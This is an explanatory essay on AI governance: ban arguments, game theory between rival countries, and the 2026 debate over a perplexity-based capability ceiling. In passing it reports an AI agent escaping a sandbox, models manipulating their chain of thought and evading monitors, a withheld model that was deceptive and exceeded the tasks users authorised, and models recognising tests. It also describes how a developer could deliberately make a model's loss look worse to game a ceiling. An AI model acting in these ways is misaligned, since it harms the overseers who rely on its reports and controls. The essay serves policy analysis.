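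A government could, for example, protect against engineered diseases by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders and by improving its monitoring of outbreaks. These measures would work against someone who had evaded a ban or had not used AI at all, and they would remain useful however efficient AI training became.

Supporters of a ban reply that resilience works only if people can still recover, as a hospital can by restoring its records after a cyberattack. They argue that nobody could restore human control after a superintelligent system had taken it. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent of research tasks in five months also counts against the expectation of gradual change, although it happened inside one company and is weak evidence of how fast the rest of the economy will change.

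The two approaches are compatible for most dangers. A government can pay for better disease monitoring and also cap training runs. They conflict mainly over openness. Resilience improves when many people can study powerful models and use them for defence, and a strict cap would prevent that.

### When two rivals would both hold back

Rivalry between countries is the main reason to expect a ban to fail. Carlsmith uses a simple two-country example to show that the outcome depends on what each country believes. Each thinks the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and about 10 per cent if neither rushes.

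Suppose each country values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 60, one in which neither rushed at 80, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. If both hold back, each can expect 0.9 × 80, or 72. The last column of the payoff table shows how the payoffs change if the countries believe the risks of rushing are only 15 and 20 per cent.

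| What the countries do | Payoff if they fear disaster | Payoff if they think the risk is small |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 72 | 72 |
| This country rushes alone | 50 | 85 |
| The rival rushes alone | 24 | 48 |
| Both rush | 37 | 66.5 |

Countries that fear disaster do best by matching each other. If the rival holds back, holding back scores 72 and rushing scores 50. If the rival rushes, rushing scores 37 and holding back scores 24. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Once both countries hold back, neither gains by rushing, but each has to trust the other enough to begin. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that sees more than about a 37 per cent chance of its rival doing the same.

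Countries that think the risk is small will rush whatever the rival does. Rushing gives a country a payoff of 85 instead of 72 if the rival holds back, and 66.5 instead of 48 if the rival rushes. Both then end up with 66.5, although they could have had 72 by holding back together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement would help both sides but each gains by breaking it. With the values assumed here, a country that puts the risk of rushing alone below 28 per cent will rush even if it trusts its rival to hold back.

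Verification can still keep the agreement in place. If inspectors discover a secret project early enough for the rival to join the race, the cheating country gets 66.5 instead of 85. If they have at least a 70 per cent chance of doing so, the average payoff from cheating is no more than about 72, and the country has no reason to try. Inspections would also help two countries that fear disaster, by giving each evidence that the other is holding back.

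Hostility can lead countries to race even when both fear disaster. If each country valued a future led by its rival at 10 instead of 60, and one in which neither rushed at 55, holding back together would be worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50 for rushing alone. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A leader who believes this will place little value on coming second. Carlsmith adds that a country that dismisses the danger completely may not want any agreement, and with more than two developers, one such country can be enough to restart the race.

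The table also supports Marcus's objection to a ban by one country, since holding back alone gives the lowest payoff in both columns. The Act's sponsors partly anticipate this by directing the government to seek international agreements, but Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause until such an agreement exists. A country with a clear lead, however, can slow down for as long as its lead lasts without letting a rival finish first, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This gains little time if the lead is only a few months.

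### Whether safety measures make the fall worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures can increase the expected harm from AI. Their argument assumes that AI is certain to fail eventually, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. They compare AI development to a climb by someone who is certain to fall, and who will fall from a greater height with better equipment.

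Safety measures that delay a failure can make it more harmful if AI grows more powerful in the meantime. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, and a failure does one unit of harm for each unit gained. With a 20 per cent chance of failure each year, the failure comes after five years on average and does 5 units of harm. If safety measures cut the yearly chance to 5 per cent, it comes after 20 years on average and does 20 units.

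A cap changes this result because it stops the climb. If nobody may go beyond the fourth step, the average harm is about 3 units without the safety measures and 3.7 with them. Safety measures still raise the height of the fall a little, but the cap limits how much, and in return people get the benefits of AI for much longer before anything goes wrong. The argument therefore supports combining safety work with a cap. The cap must be low enough, because stopping at the fourth step doesn't help if a fall from the third would kill everyone.

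The assumption that failure is certain is the easiest to dispute. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend it by arguing that fallible people design and run every safety measure, so avoiding failure for ever would require near perfection. But the yearly risk of failure can shrink over time. If it started at 5 per cent and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be less than 10 per cent.

A temporary pause is more vulnerable to the argument than a permanent cap. If developers spend the pause making AI safer and then resume, they may build much more capable systems before one fails than they would have without the pause, and the failure may be worse. Carlsmith's plan for repeated checks therefore makes sense only if safety research can make failure unlikely. Someone who believes that AI will eventually fail, whatever researchers do, has a reason to prefer the Act's permanent ban to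 its temporary pause.

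## The 2026 proposal for a shared capability ceiling

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that the leading AI companies agree on a ceiling for how capable their models may become. Companies would adopt this ceiling themselves, unlike a ban on superintelligence, which would come from governments. The ceiling would apply during training and depend partly on a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied with its own data and several objections.

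### The first calls to slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei started the exchange in September 2026 with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) later summarised its three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI development. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

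Amodei wants AI developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. But he considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave a technical reason for slowing down. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less dependable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and have become better at manipulating that reasoning. Better pretraining also lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and promised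 that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", so it argues for shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Holding back alone was also the worst outcome in Carlsmith's example of two rival countries.

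### What perplexity measures

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure on which companies could base such rules.

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs that score well, such as a program that passes its tests. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage only. Testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

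loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 80 per cent, then 50 per cent, then 20 per cent. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. The loss is their average, 0.84, and the perplexity is about 2.3. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and a perplexity of about 2.47. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among about two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures, so a ceiling on capability sets a minimum loss.

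Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. To predict the next line of a program, for example, a model needs some grasp of what the program is for. Barak made a similar argument about GPT-3.5 when he disputed that intelligence comes from agency.

### How the ceiling would work

Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). The milestone might involve better tools for monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*,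 2026). Companies would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims.

Suppose the companies set the first limit at a loss of 0.70 and chose as the milestone a monitor that catches 99 out of 100 planted acts of sabotage. Each company would measure the loss during training and stop when it reached 0.70. Once testers confirmed that the monitor met the standard, the companies could train to the next limit, perhaps 0.65.

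These numbers are invented, because Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be. OpenAI has also not said who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. The milestone may be as hard to agree on as the limit. A company that has reached the limit loses money while it waits, which gives it a reason to accept a weak monitor.

Pachocki's September essay suggests why limiting pretraining in particular might help. A chain of thought can show what a model gains by reasoning in writing, but not what it can do without writing, which is close to what perplexity measures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. A ceiling on pretraining would therefore limit the abilities that chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main monitoring method,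 is least able to detect.

### OpenAI's published curve

Pachocki also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's source code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Stanciuc writes that expert-level cybersecurity skills came later, as scores fell further. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity falls below 2.

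The scores have recently been falling much faster. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. If the new rate continues, companies that want their first limit in this range have little time to negotiate it.

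It is also unclear which abilities a limit at a given score would prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A company may be able to forecast its next model's loss without knowing its abilities. A ceiling of 0.70 could therefore stop development long before a dangerous ability appears, or just after it has appeared.

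### Whether the scores are reliable

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for publishing the data and considers perplexity a useful measure, but sees two obvious problems with it. It covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture". Scores also depend on details that differ between developers, such as the training data and the tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens).

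Two models that predict a text equally well can have different losses if their tokenisers split it into different numbers of tokens. If the negative logarithms for the whole text add up to 904 for both models, the loss is 0.904 with a tokeniser that produces 1,000 tokens and 1.13 with one that produces 800. Testers can remove this difference by dividing by the number of characters instead. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it usually produces fewer tokens. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they are, and the graph would understate progress after GPT-4.

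The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. Another objection is that developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the models may have improved more at predicting code than at anything else.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against the objection about code. Ivanov measured the perplexity of models that anyone can download on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This suggests that code is a reasonable test material, but it does not show that OpenAI's small sample is reliable.

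A shared ceiling would also need a shared test. Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast their scores fall but cannot tell which company has the better score. If the companies published a common text, it could end up in their training data, and models could then predict it from memory. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test itself, but it would need access to the companies' unreleased models.

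### Two proposals on 30 November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also acted alone, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

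Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. A fixed wait has little effect while development is slow. If a new generation takes 60 days to build, 14 more days lengthen the cycle by less than a quarter. But if AI could build its successor in a week, the wait would make each cycle three times as long, and no company that followed it could build more than 26 generations a year. Unlike a perplexity ceiling, a wait doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence, but it also doesn't limit how much a model may improve in each generation.

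A few hours after Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up Pachocki's idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading company should make the same commitment.

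The 2026 proposal calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but perplexity does not compare models with people. A model with a perplexity of 2 could be better or worse than a human at chemistry, or at deceiving someone. To limit AI "relative to people", companies would need tests that both people and models can take.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description so far, because the proposed limit has no number and therefore restricts nobody. But Pachocki does want an industry standard that would specify a number, and OpenAI's rivals might have been less willing to accept one that OpenAI had chosen alone.

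### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which Mowshowitz had called for four days earlier. Mowshowitz had also complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability without naming a concrete measure. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

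One limitation is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his essay, lists the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
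| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Points on such an index are not equal units of ability, so a 15-point gap has no fixed meaning, but Kaplan's argument depends only on the order of the models. A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

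*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) had described the same weakness in planned AI laws almost two years earlier. Most were based on the assumption that AI would advance through larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to models that reason before they answer. Mowshowitz similarly infers from OpenAI's curve that almost all of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training after pretraining, because the loss hardly changed in those nearly three years.

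Kaplan's examples come from that period, when pretraining was improving slowly. The loss has fallen quickly since early 2026, so it probably reflects more of the recent progress. The objection is decisive against a ceiling on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "other measurements" as well, and the objection is weaker against a ceiling that combines several measures.

### How to fail a test on purpose

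The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could cheat. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay, explains that a developer could adjust the training so that the loss gets worse while the model remains just as capable. This would cost almost nothing. A ceiling would give companies a reason to make a model look worse than it is, whereas they usually want their models to score well on tests.

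Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and its developer modifies it to give each correct token nine tenths of its original probability and spread the rest over meaningless tokens. The loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to 0.805. By this measure, the model appears to have lost most of a year's progress at OpenAI's recent rate. The developer can restore its full ability for customers by filtering out the meaningless tokens. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

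Inspectors could look for models that do much better on other tests than their loss would suggest. But reinforcement learning produces the same pattern even when the company has been honest, as o3's scores show. To tell whether a company had cheated, inspectors would need access inside it to examine how it trained the model and calculated the score.

### Whether a ceiling would make training riskier

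The third drawback Kaplan names is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A faulty environment might reward the kind of cheating that Vaid studied in programming agents.

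Pachocki had warned in September that a model whose thoughts seem aligned may, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to adjust those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He and Kaplan agree that reinforcement learning can damage alignment, but Pachocki also worries that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. A ceiling on pretraining might leave companies with models that behave worse but are easier to monitor. Neither has published data showing which effect is larger.

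Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another problem that Anthropic raised, which is that companies could spend the time under a ceiling finding better ways to train models. When the ceiling rose, they could apply these improvements all at once, and capability would jump. Pachocki himself thinks that fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, with help from AI. Raising the ceiling in small steps would make each jump smaller, but only if companies had to reach a new milestone before every step.

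### How much a ceiling would slow AI

Ivanov tried to estimate how much models can improve while their perplexity stays the same. The analysis covers 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It uses each model's release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

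At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models with no limit on perplexity. Progress from sources other than pretraining was about 52 per cent as fast as progress overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same were true of the leading companies, a ceiling would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

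The effect could be smaller, because a ceiling would push companies to work harder on the methods still available to them. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the most advanced closed models. Still, a ceiling that halves the pace could be worthwhile if it gives monitoring research time to catch up, and Ivanov suggests that halving the pace might even be the right amount of slowdown.

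Perplexity has one clear advantage over the computing caps that Aguirre and others have proposed, because it reflects the gains in training efficiency that weaken such caps. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the state of the art. All the models below 10²⁶ would have been allowed under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

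### More measures, and people to check them

Kaplan would track loss and three things it misses: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability includes the gains from reinforcement learning. A model's ability to evade monitoring affects whether people can still supervise it. The speedup in research shows how close a company is to recursive self-improvement, which Kaplan says developers must avoid unless humans oversee it.

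These measures have weaknesses too. A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining, but can measure overall capability only after later training, when a dangerous model may already exist. A model that is good at evading monitors might hide this ability in a test. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend on how a company counts its tasks. But a company would find it harder to manipulate four measures than one, particularly since lowering a model's overall score would usually mean making a worse product.

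Somebody still has to check the results. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this, because their access, similar to an employee's, would let them see how a company calculated its loss and whether it had altered the model first. OpenAI's proposal has no such inspector. Evaluators at Anthropic cannot check OpenAI or Google, so a shared ceiling would need evaluators at every leading company, with permission to compare their findings. Kaplan has offered to share data with OpenAI and other companies, which would help with the comparison but would not replace an independent check.

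### Withholding a finished model

OpenAI has also limited AI in a simpler way, by not releasing a model. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

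The decision to withhold a model is based on more direct evidence of danger than a capability ceiling is. Testers examine how the model behaves, whereas perplexity measures only how well it predicts text. A ceiling could stop a well-behaved model because its perplexity was too low, and allow a deceptive one whose perplexity was slightly higher. Withholding one model also sacrifices less. OpenAI gave up the income from GPT-6.1 Astra for a few weeks, but a ceiling would block every further gain from pretraining until the company reached the milestone.

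The disadvantage of restricting release is that the decision comes after training. The withheld model still exists, so somebody could steal its weights, and its developer could use it to help build the next one. It could also do harm during testing, as the escape that led to OpenAI's September pause showed. Anthropic's loss curve includes three internal models, from August, September and November, that the company has not released. The November model scores well above its best public one. Rules about release do not restrict how a company uses such models internally, but a ceiling on training would prevent it from building them.

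A company that withholds a model also has to judge for itself whether its tests can be trusted, and then give up income because of the results. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that companies sometimes act on such tests. But its competitors did not have to wait, and as models learn to recognise tests, a good result will become weaker evidence of safety. A shared ceiling would depend less on how a model behaves in a test, though it would still rely on honest measurement of the model's loss.

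### What the White House accord requires

The closest the companies have come to an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Altman describes it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices that make AI systems safer. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

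Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to deadlines under the accord. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments sets a maximum perplexity or any other limit on capability. Altman suggested only that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals.

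The auditors could become the inspectors that OpenAI's proposal lacks, if the companies let them examine training runs as well as internal procedures. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that fell behind its rivals could withdraw without breaking any law. All six companies are American, so a shared ceiling would give Chinese developers a chance to catch up unless they accepted it too. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. The hotline would not restrict the models that either country trains.
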